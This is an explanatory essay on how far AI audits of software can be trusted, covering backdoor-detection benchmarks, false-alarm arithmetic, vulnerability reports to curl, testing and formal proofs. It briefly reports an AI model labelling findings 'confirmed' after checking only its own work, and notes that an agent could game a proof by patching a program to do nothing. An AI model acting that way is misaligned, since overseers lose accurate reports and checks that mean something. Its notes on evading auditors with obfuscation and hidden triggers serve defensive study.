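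The leaderboard in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the planted problems and raised false alarms on 17% of the clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms. These averages combine very different results, as shown by the task-by-task breakdowns in Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* and *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh*, which cover three runs per task.

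| Runs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 Codex, top effort |
|---|---|---|
| All planted problems, solved | 28 of 57 | 26 of 57 |
| dnsmasq, one binary | 21 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| lighttpd and Dropbear, one binary | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Choosing among several binaries | 7 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Clean programs, false alarms | 4 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the models had to name a location, they succeeded only in dnsmasq. Both detection rates would have been much lower if the benchmark had contained fewer dnsmasq tasks. The three Dropbear tasks concern a broken login check. A login server is supposed to let people in, so nothing in the list of imported functions looks out of place, and Grabowski and colleagues observe that models struggle when a backdoor resembles a legitimate way in. The hidden rule for code 77 in the benefits calculator is probably closer to the Dropbear case than to the dnsmasq backdoor,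 since a program that computes payments is supposed to contain rules that change them.

GPT-5.2 Codex's false alarm rate of zero comes from 24 runs on eight tasks, which used clean versions of four programs. If its actual rate were 11.7%, it would still complete 24 independent runs without a false alarm 5% of the time, because 0.883²⁴ ≈ 0.05. But runs on the same program are not independent, and if each task counts only once, the same calculation allows a rate of up to 31%. The result is encouraging, but the actual rate could still be high enough to make large-scale screening impractical.

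These results are also old. In late November 2026, the leaderboard listed no model newer than GPT-5.4, and the two models in the table date from December 2025 and February 2026. The models that now lead SRE-Bench might do far better, but anyone can download BinaryAudit's tasks, so a high score from a later model could partly reflect contamination. The effort setting matters here too, as GPT-5.2 Codex found only 9% of the planted problems at its default setting.

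### One program in a hundred

Suppose a government agency uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to screen 10,000 programs, and one in 100 has a backdoor. Of the 100 programs with backdoors, the model finds 49 and misses 51. Of the 9,900 clean programs, it flags 17%, or 1,683. The agency now has 1,732 alarms, of which 49 are right, or 2.8%. It also has 8,268 clean reports, of which 51 are wrong, so a clean report has lowered the risk for a program from 1% to about 0.6%. (The true figure may be slightly lower, since some of the 51 programs could have drawn an alarm at the wrong address, which BinaryAudit counts as a miss.)

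In general,

P(problem | alarm) = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f],

P(problem | clean report) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

The table applies these formulas to other rates. The last three rows use assumed values for auditors much better than any BinaryAudit has measured.

| Auditor | d | f | Base rate | An alarm is right | Risk after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% | 1 in 100 | 2.8% | 0.62% |
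| GPT-5.2 Codex, as measured | 46% | 0% | 1 in 100 | 100% | 0.54% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, if f is 11.7% | 46% | 11.7% | 1 in 100 | 3.8% | 0.61% |
| Assumed, strong | 90% | 1% | 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.10% |
| Assumed, very strong | 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 91% | 0.01% |
| Assumed, very strong | 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.0001% |

The two rows for GPT-5.2 Codex differ only in whether they use the measured false alarm rate of 0% or the 11.7% that 24 clean runs can't rule out. An alarm is certain to be right if the rate is 0%, but almost certain to be wrong if it is 11.7%. Anyone who wants to use a model for screening therefore needs to test it on hundreds or thousands of clean programs. Benchmark designers rarely do this, although it takes less work than planting backdoors.

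Probably far fewer than one in 100 ordinary commercial programs contain a backdoor. If one in 10,000 does, ten out of eleven alarms from even the very strong auditor would be false. Grabowski and colleagues say that practical malware detection needs a false alarm rate below 0.001%. At that rate, and with a backdoor in one program in 10,000, an auditor that finds 99% of backdoors would be right in about 91% of its alarms. Across the models in their original article, the false alarm rate was 28%.

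An alarm with a 2.8% chance of being right can still be worth checking if it comes with an address. That chance is just above the 2.4% at which an hour's check was worthwhile for the city engineer in the code 77 example. Gemini's runs in BinaryAudit cost an average of $0.69, so screening 10,000 programs at that price would cost the agency about $6,900. Checking the 1,732 alarms at an hour each would take about 35 hours for each backdoor found. Most of the cost is human time, so a lower false alarm rate would save more money than a cheaper model would.

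The same alarm is much more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. If a workshop with stuck trains puts the chance of a hidden lock at 50%, and Gemini's error rates are the same for train software, an alarm raises that probability to 74%. A clean report lowers it only to 38%, so the workshop should keep looking.

### What a clean report is worth

A clean report multiplies the odds of a problem by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the share of problems the auditor finds and f is its false alarm rate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro this factor is 0.51/0.83, or about 0.61. A small f barely affects the result, so GPT-5.2 Codex's clean reports lower the odds hardly more than Gemini's, even though it raised no false alarms on clean programs. To cut the odds by a factor of ten, an auditor has to find at least 90% of the problems.

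Running the audit several times and accepting the program only if every run comes back clean catches more problems than a single run, but fewer than it would if each run missed problems independently. GPT-5.2 Codex solved the planted-problem tasks in 46% of its runs, so three independent runs would solve a task at least once 84% of the time. It solved only 11 of the 19 tasks (58%) at least once, including six that it solved every time. Adding Gemini's three runs brings the total to 13, which leaves six tasks that neither model solved in any run. Repetition also adds false alarms. Gemini flagged three of the eight clean tasks in at least one run.

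The wording of the request also limits what a clean report can show. An agent asked to look for backdoors may ignore a rule that wrongly halves someone's benefits, because the rule doesn't give anyone unauthorized access. "No backdoor found" would then be accurate, but a claimant couldn't use it to judge whether the software calculates benefits correctly. A buyer should read a clean report as the result of searching for one kind of problem with one method, whose detection rate may or may not have been measured, and not as a mathematical proof that the problem is absent.

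Clean reports from people have the same weakness. OpenSSL is an encryption library that a large part of the internet depends on, and specialists have examined its source code for decades. In January 2026 its developers announced 12 new vulnerabilities. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, by the security company AISLE, reports that the company's AI system found all of them and that three had been in the code since 1998–2000. The article covers AISLE's successes and doesn't give the number of rejected OpenSSL reports, so it is evidence that the system can find what people miss but doesn't show how often the system is wrong.

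### Thousands of candidate flaws

BinaryAudit has only 19 problems, and they are artificial. Project Glasswing has produced far more evidence about real flaws. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to help secure important software with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company also uses its models to search open-source programs for flaws, and publishes counts of the results on a public dashboard. Most of these flaws are mistakes rather than backdoors, and the models can read the source code, so the task is easier than auditing a stripped binary.

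According to Anthropic (2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, a precision of 94.2% among the reviewed candidates. We can't calculate a detection rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many flaws the models missed, or a false alarm rate, because the firms didn't review a set of clean programs.

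The firms reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most severe, so the unreviewed ones may be less accurate. Confirmed flaws also include duplicates and flaws that the developers won't fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In November Anthropic lowered its total of flaws reported to developers, partly because many turned out to be duplicates of its own findings. Of the 5,087 flaws in the new total, 3,225 went to developers without an outside review.

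Many of the flaws are unusually easy to confirm. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how the agent reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it. They concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors while the program runs, so the agent can provide a witness, which is an input that triggers the error. The team had earlier sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the developers of Firefox, who confirmed every one. No such tool exists for an unfair payment rule. The calculator will run the code 77 rule without any error, so someone has to compare it with the city's published rules to see the problem.

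Claims about severity are even harder to check. Carlini and colleagues report that their contractors gave the same severity rating as Claude for 89% of 198 flaws. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a large gap between Claude's ratings and those of the software's developers. Among the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, and the developers 51.3%. The developers know better how people use their software and whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, but they may also have a reason to play down flaws in their own work.

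Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts the confirmation rate itself, then 91.4%, because the ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries but only 202 fixed flaws. That comparison is weaker than it looks because Anthropic withdraws an entry and creates a new one when someone edits the details, so a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false finding. The number of fixes also depends largely on how much time volunteer developers have.

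### Five vulnerabilities or forty-one problems

In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, complained about worthless vulnerability reports that people had generated with AI. curl is a program for transferring data, with about 176,000 lines of code, and it runs in most phones, cars and televisions. AISLE cites Stenberg's estimates from July 2025 that about 20% of submissions were of this kind and only 5% of all submissions described a real vulnerability. curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. But during the same period, AISLE's own system found five vulnerabilities in curl that the project accepted.

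A few months later the worthless reports had almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that submissions in the spring arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all with signs of AI use, and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had risen to 15% or 16%. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, and the end of the payments may also have helped by removing the incentive to submit a guess.

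Curl then received a report from the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", but the model had confirmed them only by checking its own work. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the curl security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty findings that it classed as ordinary bugs, and these were almost all correct.

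In November, a scan by Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* classifies five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. The wrong report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real problem, which is close to the 94.2% that the outside firms confirmed. But only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. The percentages differ because each report claimed both that the code misbehaves, which was nearly always true, and that an attacker could benefit, which was usually false. A buyer who hears that an auditor is "over 90% accurate" should ask which claim the figure refers to.

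curl also offers a rare hint about missed problems. The May scan found one vulnerability, and Stenberg noted that the report expected none in curl's most thoroughly tested parts and found none there. In April Stenberg had predicted that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in all of 2026. By November the project had confirmed 81, so at least 30 came after the prediction. Some may be in code that didn't exist in May, since curl changes every day. Even so, a reader who took the short list in May to mean that almost nothing was left would probably have been wrong.

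### When the author expects the audit

None of these error rates was measured on software whose author had prepared for the auditor. The curl bugs were honest mistakes by its developers. Grabowski and colleagues describe their backdoors as not particularly sophisticated and say a skilled analyst could spot them fairly easily. Volkswagen's diesel software shows how an error rate changes when the developer knows the emissions test in advance.

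The official emissions test ran a car on rollers through a fixed, published speed profile so that results from different cars would be comparable. This test works well for a car with a worn catalyst or a badly designed engine, because the fault is present in the laboratory as well as on the road. Volkswagen's software, however, used stored driving profiles to distinguish such a test from ordinary driving. The cars passed in the laboratory, but the US Environmental Protection Agency stated in 2015 that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The test's detection rate for ordinary faults couldn't be used to predict whether it would catch these cars, since their extra emissions occurred only when the software found no sign of a test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, which the official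 procedure didn't include.

A detection rate is an average over different kinds of problem. If the share of problems of kind i is wᵢ, and the auditor finds that kind with probability dᵢ, then

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

A benchmark's designers choose the shares. In BinaryAudit, GPT-5.2 Codex always solved six of the 19 tasks, sometimes solved five and never solved eight, which averages to 46% when every task has the same share. An author who knows which kinds of problem an auditor always misses can write programs that contain only those kinds. The dᵢ stay the same, but the detection rate for that author's programs falls to zero.

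At a detection rate of zero, a clean report provides no reassurance. With Gemini's false alarm rate, it even raises the risk from 1% to 1.2%, because clean programs sometimes set off an alarm and these backdoors never do. Evasion raises the risk proportionally more for a good auditor. The very strong auditor in the table finds 99% of backdoors and leaves a risk of 0.01% after a clean report. If one backdoor author in ten can evade it completely, its overall detection rate drops only to 89%, but the risk after a clean report rises to 0.11%, eleven times as high. A measurement that included no hostile authors would not reveal this increase.

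BinaryAudit provides limited direct evidence of the effect. Three of its dnsmasq backdoors also exist in an obfuscated version, which the researchers made harder to read. Across these three backdoors, Gemini and GPT-5.2 Codex each found the plain versions in all nine runs and the obfuscated versions in six of nine. For one backdoor, both models fell from three successes in three runs to one. The samples are small, and the newest models may handle obfuscation better. SRE-Bench's protected binaries, for example, hardly affected GPT-6 Astra's score.

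Names and comments are a more ordinary source of error, because the party under audit writes them. Volkswagen's "acoustic condition" is one example. Weak models did much worse on SRE-Bench without names, but that experiment removed true names. A false name could do more harm, because the agent might accept it instead of investigating. In dnsmasq, Claude Opus 4.6 was misled even by an innocent explanation it had come up with itself.

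Comments can also help an auditor catch an author's mistakes or deception. Stenberg lists as an advantage of AI analyzers that they can notice when a comment describes one thing and the code does another, which conventional tools can't do. An auditor with undocumented source code could use this by running the agent twice, once on the original text and once with the comments deleted and the names replaced by neutral labels. If a finding appears in only one version, or the agent judges a suspicious function harmless only when its name is visible, a person should read that function. A stripped binary has no comments, but an auditor should treat the text of its error messages and menus with the same caution.

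Grabowski and colleagues expect malware writers to adapt their software to publicly available AI models, and conclude that defenders will need private ones. The road test in the Volkswagen case followed the same logic, since people can't prepare as well for a test they haven't seen. But secrecy makes the auditor harder to check. If a regulator accuses a vendor on the basis of a private model, neither the vendor nor a court can measure that model's false alarm rate. A regulator could keep the test programs and instructions secret while letting an independent laboratory measure and publish the error rates, though those rates would cover only the malware writers that the laboratory had thought to imitate.

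## Checking an audit by running the program

A vendor or court that can't measure an auditor's error rates can still check many of the auditor's claims by running the program on the input in the witness and looking at the result.

Running an attack program can confirm a flaw even when nobody fully understands the attack. Carlini and colleagues spent several days verifying and writing up attack programs that Claude Mythos Preview had written for Linux, and still expected their explanation to contain mistakes. But they were very confident that the attacks worked, because running one gave them full control of the machine. Running a program can also reveal mistakes in a careful reading of its code. Someone who read the source code around a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, might have concluded that a standard defense made the flaw harmless. Building the attack showed that the compiler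 had left the defense out of that function.

Besides the input, a usable witness should include a cryptographic fingerprint of the binary, because otherwise the vendor can suggest, as Newag's spokesman did, that someone altered the software. It should also record the settings, the date on the clock and the exact commands. It needs a control as well, which is a second run that differs only in the suspected cause. For example, if the program calculates a payment of 300 euros for a file with code 77, a second run of the same file without the code must yield 600 euros to show that the code halved the payment.

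### What a run can settle

The four claims about the benefits calculator differ in what a run can do for them.

| Claim | A run that would confirm it | A run that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: code 77 halves the payment | Two files that differ only in code 77 give 600 and 300 euros | The same two files give equal payments |
| Structure: the program has four modules | None | None, unless the claim implies a testable prediction |
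| Flow: income reaches the vendor's server | An unusual income figure appears in a message to that server | None, since a later run might still send it |
| Absence: nothing else in the file leaves | None | Any other field from the file appears in an outgoing message |

Equal payments refute the existence claim only as the agent worded it. The rule may still exist with a second condition, such as applying only to housing claims. Testing a corrected version of the agent's claim would require a new pair of files.

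To check the flow claim, the tester should pick an income unlikely to turn up by chance, such as 48,213.07, then repeat the run with a different figure to see whether the message changes with it. If the program encrypts its messages, the tester has to record the text just before encryption.

Searching the traffic for known values can miss an implicit flow, such as when the program contacts server B only if the identity number begins with 7. A better test is to change one field at a time, keep everything else the same (including the clock and any random numbers), and compare all outgoing traffic. Two runs, one with an identity number beginning with 6 and the other with one beginning with 7, would then reveal the contact with server B.

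### Differential testing, step by step

A witness checks one claim at a time. To check a longer description, such as an account of how the calculator computes housing benefit, someone can rebuild the program from the audit's description. A tester then runs the rebuild and the original on the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs, a method called differential testing.

1. Choose a component and list everything it reads and changes, such as the claimant's file, the settings, the clock, the payment, the log and any network messages.
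2. Give the description to a programmer or agent who has never seen the binary. Someone with the binary could silently correct mistakes in the description, and the test would pass for the wrong reason.
3. Collect inputs, including real files, files at the limits of each rule and random files.
4. Run both programs on each input from the same starting state, and compare effects as well as outputs. Two programs can compute the same payment while only one of them contacts the vendor.
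5. For each difference, look for the smallest input that still produces it, then work out whether the description, the rebuild or the test setup is at fault.

Suppose the audit states that housing benefit is 40% of the amount by which income falls short of 1,500 euros, rounded to the nearest euro, while the binary drops the cents. For an income of 1,000, the original program and the one rebuilt from the audit both pay 200. For an income of 1,001, the shortfall is 499, and 40% of that is 199.60, so the rebuild pays 200 and the original pays 199. With incomes in whole euros, the programs disagree on two out of every five amounts, so a handful of files will expose the error. Omitting the code 77 rule could go undetected for much longer, because the two programs may agree on every test file if the files use only codes from the city's published list.

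### How well agents rebuild programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a benchmark. An agent receives an executable program and its documentation, and has to write source code for a program that behaves the same way. It can use any programming language but has no internet access. File permissions let it run the original program but not read it, so it cannot use a decompiler. The 200 tasks are drawn from open-source projects ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg.

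The expected results come from the original program. Another agent ran each original on many inputs and recorded the text it printed, its exit code (a number that signals success or failure) and the files it changed. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. Yang and colleagues discarded tests that the original didn't pass consistently. They also removed tests that a dummy program could pass. This is a useful precaution for any auditor, because passing a test that accepts every program is no evidence that a rebuild matches the original. Before they added automatic checks for weak tests, the dummy passed 18.5% of the tests.

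None of the nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Agents submitted their work before reaching the limits on time or steps in 98.1% of runs, so an agent's decision that it has finished is poor evidence that its rebuild is right. These scores date from May 2026, and the newest models may do much better. However, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate for Claude Fable 5 on ProgramBench, which suggests that any score under that model's name would belong to a weaker substitute.

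Opus 4.7 did far better on a similar benchmark, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which covers 25 programs. Agents can again run the original program but not read its code, and their rebuild has to print exactly the same output. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks when MirrorCode launched in June. The two results aren't directly comparable because the programs differ, but the working conditions probably explain much of the gap. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench, while a single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600. MirrorCode's agents can also compare their rebuild with the expected output on some of the tests while working. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing a table of answers.

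Both benchmarks use mostly public programs, which the models may partly remember. Even so, the rebuilds of gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, show how a small difference from the original can remain. The best ones passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI reasonably calls them near-perfect, but a hidden rule in a benefits calculator would cause the same kind of isolated failure, and only a test that triggered the rule would reveal it.

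### What 10,000 matching runs show

Suppose the original and the rebuild disagree on a share p of all inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 runs without a mismatch, the bound is 0.03%. If the city makes 200,000 payments a year, up to 60 of them could still be wrong. Lowering the bound to one wrong payment a year takes 600,000 matching runs. This is practical for a small program, which would finish in 100 minutes at 100 runs per second.

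The bound applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. If the files are a random sample of last year's claims, the bound covers claims like those. The formula doesn't apply to the tests in ProgramBench, because they are not a random sample. An agent wrote them to reach as many parts of the program as possible.

Random testing also gives no useful protection against a deliberate trigger. Suppose the calculator hands over control to anyone who submits a file containing one particular 8-byte value. A random value has one chance in 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, of matching, so 10,000 random files have a chance of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of setting off the trigger. A clean result is almost exactly as likely with the trigger as without it, so it leaves the probability of a trigger almost unchanged. The 0.03% bound is still correct, since the true mismatch rate is far lower, but an attacker who knows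 the value succeeds every time. At a million random files per second, a tester would need about 1.75 million years for a 95% chance of finding the trigger.

A tester who can look inside the program can do better than guess blindly. If the code compares the eight bytes one at a time and the tester can see how many comparisons succeed, the tester needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts to find the value. If the value is stored in the binary, the tester can copy it into a file. The program's author can defeat both methods by storing only a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of the value that can't practically be reversed. The comparison remains in the code, so an auditor can still find it by reading.

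Coverage tools help direct that reading. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing, and tools for binaries measure the same thing for blocks of instructions. In a sample of 100 programs from ProgramBench, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average, but only 46.7% for FFmpeg. High coverage doesn't show that a rebuild is right, because a line can give the right result on a thousand inputs and the wrong one on the next, as with the changed comparison in `decode6`. The list of lines that never ran is more useful to an auditor than the percentage. If the tests cover the payment module except for one block that halves the result, the auditor should find out what would make that block run.

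### Testing properties when there is no rebuild

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs in search of a counterexample. For example, a function that sorts numbers in ascending order should never put a larger number before a smaller one. The tester doesn't need a second program to compare outputs against.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 come up with the rules, or properties, to test. The agent read a Python module's code, documentation, function names and comments, and looked at how other code used each function. It was told to test only properties claimed in the code. It then wrote tests for Hypothesis, a tool that generates the inputs, and ran them. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the program or the test was wrong.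 When a test passed, it considered whether the test checked anything. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, also by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a case where this second question led the agent to notice that its test hid every error. The corrected test found a bug.

One property, taken from statistics, was that samples from the Wald distribution can't be negative. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative ones because of a rounding problem. Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* shows the agent looking for existing tests of the function to learn what people expected of it. The agent was right about the bug but proposed an incorrect fix, so the researchers wrote their own, which NumPy's developers accepted.

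Across 100 packages, the agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56. Maaz and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 50, after excluding the fifth of reports that Claude had scored lowest. They judged 28 valid (56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%) and 16 (32%) both valid and worth reporting to the developers. The share for all 984 could be lower because of the exclusion. Of the 21 reports to which Claude gave full marks under a later scoring scheme, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

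Many reports failed even though each was supposed to contain a short script that reproduces the behavior, because a script can prove what a program does but not that the behavior is wrong. For example, the agent correctly reported that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returns a date that isn't a Sunday, but the developers replied that this is intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. Even the two reviewers often disagreed before discussing their decisions. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement.

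This problem is worse for a stripped binary, which lacks most of the names and comments that the agent relied on. The properties have to come from outside the program. For the benefits calculator, a good property from the city's published rules is that changing a field the rules don't mention must not change the payment. If the code field has 100 possible values, a tester can try all 100 on each claim in a sample. If the sample includes a claim to which the code 77 rule applies, this would reveal the rule without anyone reading the program or knowing the correct payment.

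More recent models are good at finding inputs that random testing would miss. *PBT-Bench* contains 365 bugs planted in Python libraries so that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger them. To find them, an agent has to read the documentation and design suitable inputs. According to the PBT-Bench site, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 83.4% of the bugs with property-based tests and 76.7% when it could test however it liked. Qwen 3.6 Plus found 78.0% and 53.5%. These detection rates apply to documented libraries with readable source code, and they don't measure how often the models raised false alarms.

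### Returning to the original binary

An auditor can also use reconstructed code to find possible vulnerabilities and the original binary to test them. Carlini and colleagues did this with commercial browsers and operating systems. Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from a stripped binary. The team then gave agents both the reconstruction and the binary, and told them to look for vulnerabilities and validate them against the binary "where appropriate". They repeated this many times for each program, working offline.

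The results included ways to crash servers remotely and to take full control of smartphones. In April none of the vendors had fixed the flaws, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of two of the reports. Once the reports come out, anyone can check them against the fingerprints. But Carlini and colleagues don't give an error rate for this work, and the phrase "where appropriate" left the agents to decide when to check.

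If the reconstruction contains a flaw that the model invented, an attack on it will fail against the original program, and the auditor can drop the claim. But if the reconstruction has lost a real flaw, as some of LLM4Decompile's rewrites did, an agent that looks for ideas only in the reconstruction may never think to test for it. Some runs should therefore start from the binary itself.

### Differences between the test and real use

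Testers usually run an unknown program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do any damage. But isolation changes what the program can access. A calculator that can't reach the vendor's server may never prepare the message that would have contained the claimant's income. The tester can supply a substitute server, but if an agent wrote it, as with Intezer's rebuilt Slack, the substitute may reproduce the agent's misunderstandings. The sandbox may also lack the database, the settings file or the nightly upload program that the city uses. Some software, like Volkswagen's, behaves differently when it detects a test.

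Testers can vary some of these conditions. A tester who can set the clock would find the compressor condition in train 31WE-015 in at most 365 runs, one for each date in a year. Behavior that depends on chance is harder to detect. Yang and colleagues dropped tests with inconsistent results, which is sensible for a benchmark. An auditor who did the same could discard the only evidence of a rule that applies at random.

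### Claims that no test can decide

Some claims, such as "the calculator eventually deletes every claimant's file", remain undecided however many times the tester runs the program. A thousand deletions don't confirm this claim, because the calculator may not delete the next file, and a file that is still there after a year doesn't refute it, because "eventually" has no deadline. "Within 30 days" would make the claim refutable, so an auditor should ask for a time limit wherever the contract or the law supplies one. Running the calculator also can't show what the vendor does with an income figure after receiving it, or why the programmers included code 77.

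Testing normally can't establish an absence claim either, except for small components. A function that depends only on one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. At a million runs per second, a tester can try them all in 72 minutes, which proves the function correct if every result is right. With two such numbers, the same test would take about 585,000 years.

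## Checking an audit by mathematical proof

A proof can cover whole ranges of inputs at once, so a few lines can settle a question that would take hundreds of thousands of years to settle by testing. Proving properties of programs this way is called formal verification. Suppose the benefits calculator copies each claimant's name into a 64-byte buffer (a reserved stretch of memory).

```
void copy_name(char *out, const char *in, size_t len) {
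    if (len > 64) len = 64;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++) out[i] = in[i];
}
```

An auditor wants to know that no input makes this function write outside its buffer. If W(x) is the set of positions, counted from the start of the buffer, that the function writes to on input x, the property is

∀x ∀i (i ∈ W(x) → 0 ≤ i < 64).

The length `len` can have 2⁶⁴ different values, but the proof needs only two cases. If `len` is more than 64, the first line reduces it to 64; otherwise it is already 64 or less. The counter `i` starts at 0 and goes up by one on each pass of the loop, and the function writes only while `i` is less than `len`, so 0 ≤ i < len ≤ 64 at every write. The loop part of this argument uses an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass keeps true, which here is 0 ≤ i ≤ len.

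The theorem covers only writes, so it remains true even if the function reads past the end of the name. If another part of the program passes a length of 60 for a name of 10 bytes, the function also copies the 50 bytes that follow the name in memory, which might belong to another claimant.

### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

Rocq and Lean are languages for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking it is mechanical. A fact that an agent invents in a prose audit may go unnoticed, whereas the kernel will reject a proof with an invented step. People therefore need to trust the kernel, which experts can examine once, rather than the model that wrote the proof.

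Checking proofs by computer allows people to accept proofs that nobody could read. Anthropic says Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard commented that the proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics. The theorem fits on one line (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2), so anyone can check that Claude proved the right statement. Theorems about software are usually much longer, and they depend on a description of the machine.

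The kernel also accepts axioms, which are statements the author assumes without proof. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about Binder, a part of Linux that passes messages between programs. The proof assumes one axiom about the size of data types. It shows that the code that unpacks the bytes a program sends returns a valid object or an error and never crashes, whatever those bytes are. The axiom may well be harmless, but a reader has to know about it. The Ethereum Foundation, explaining a proof about another system, says a reader still has to trust the axioms, the theorem statements and the tools that translate code into Lean, among other things.

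### Proofs about 123 libraries

Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work to be practical for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company.

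The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes the input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the team turned these tests into theorems. They compiled each library and harness into a single binary for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. They built in AddressSanitizer and a similar tool, so that a memory error would crash the program instead of going unnoticed. A conventional program then combined the binary with a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux to produce the theorem, and Claude wrote a proof in Rocq. For a binary b, the theorem is roughly

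∀x ∀e (size(x) < 64 MB → b exits normally on input x in environment e),

where e covers every memory layout and every response from the operating system that the model allows. Exiting normally also means that the program doesn't run forever, which no amount of testing could establish. Some harnesses check more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and stops with an error when the result differs, the theorem also establishes that the data always survive.

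The team proved such theorems for 239 harnesses. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and a binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, but Lim and colleagues list the price of having a model write them among the obstacles to making verification routine. The 239 are all successes, so they don't show how likely an attempt on a new program is to succeed.

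Many theorems were false at first because the library had a bug. Claude found hundreds of these bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. After finding a bug, Claude patched the library, and the team generated a new theorem for the patched binary. An agent could cheat by patching the program to do nothing, so that it never crashes. The team therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch. Users of these libraries should still check which version the theorem covers, because an older copy may have the bug that Claude removed.

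Lim and colleagues list two things that someone has to trust besides the checker. The theorem must express what people mean by "correct", and the model must match real processors and the real Linux.

### One read or two

Lim and colleagues argue that a fuzz harness is a poor specification, and they made up a small library to show why. The library reads a stream in portions, where `cap` is the size of the stream and `pos` is the current position in it.

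```
if (pos >= cap) return 0;
if (len > cap) len = cap;
memcpy(buf, data + pos, len);
pos += len;
```

The second line should limit `len` to what remains, `cap - pos`. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, so `pos` is always 0 and the theorem that this harness never crashes is true despite the mistake. But an ordinary program might read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream. The second read would start at position 40 and end at 80, 16 bytes past the end.

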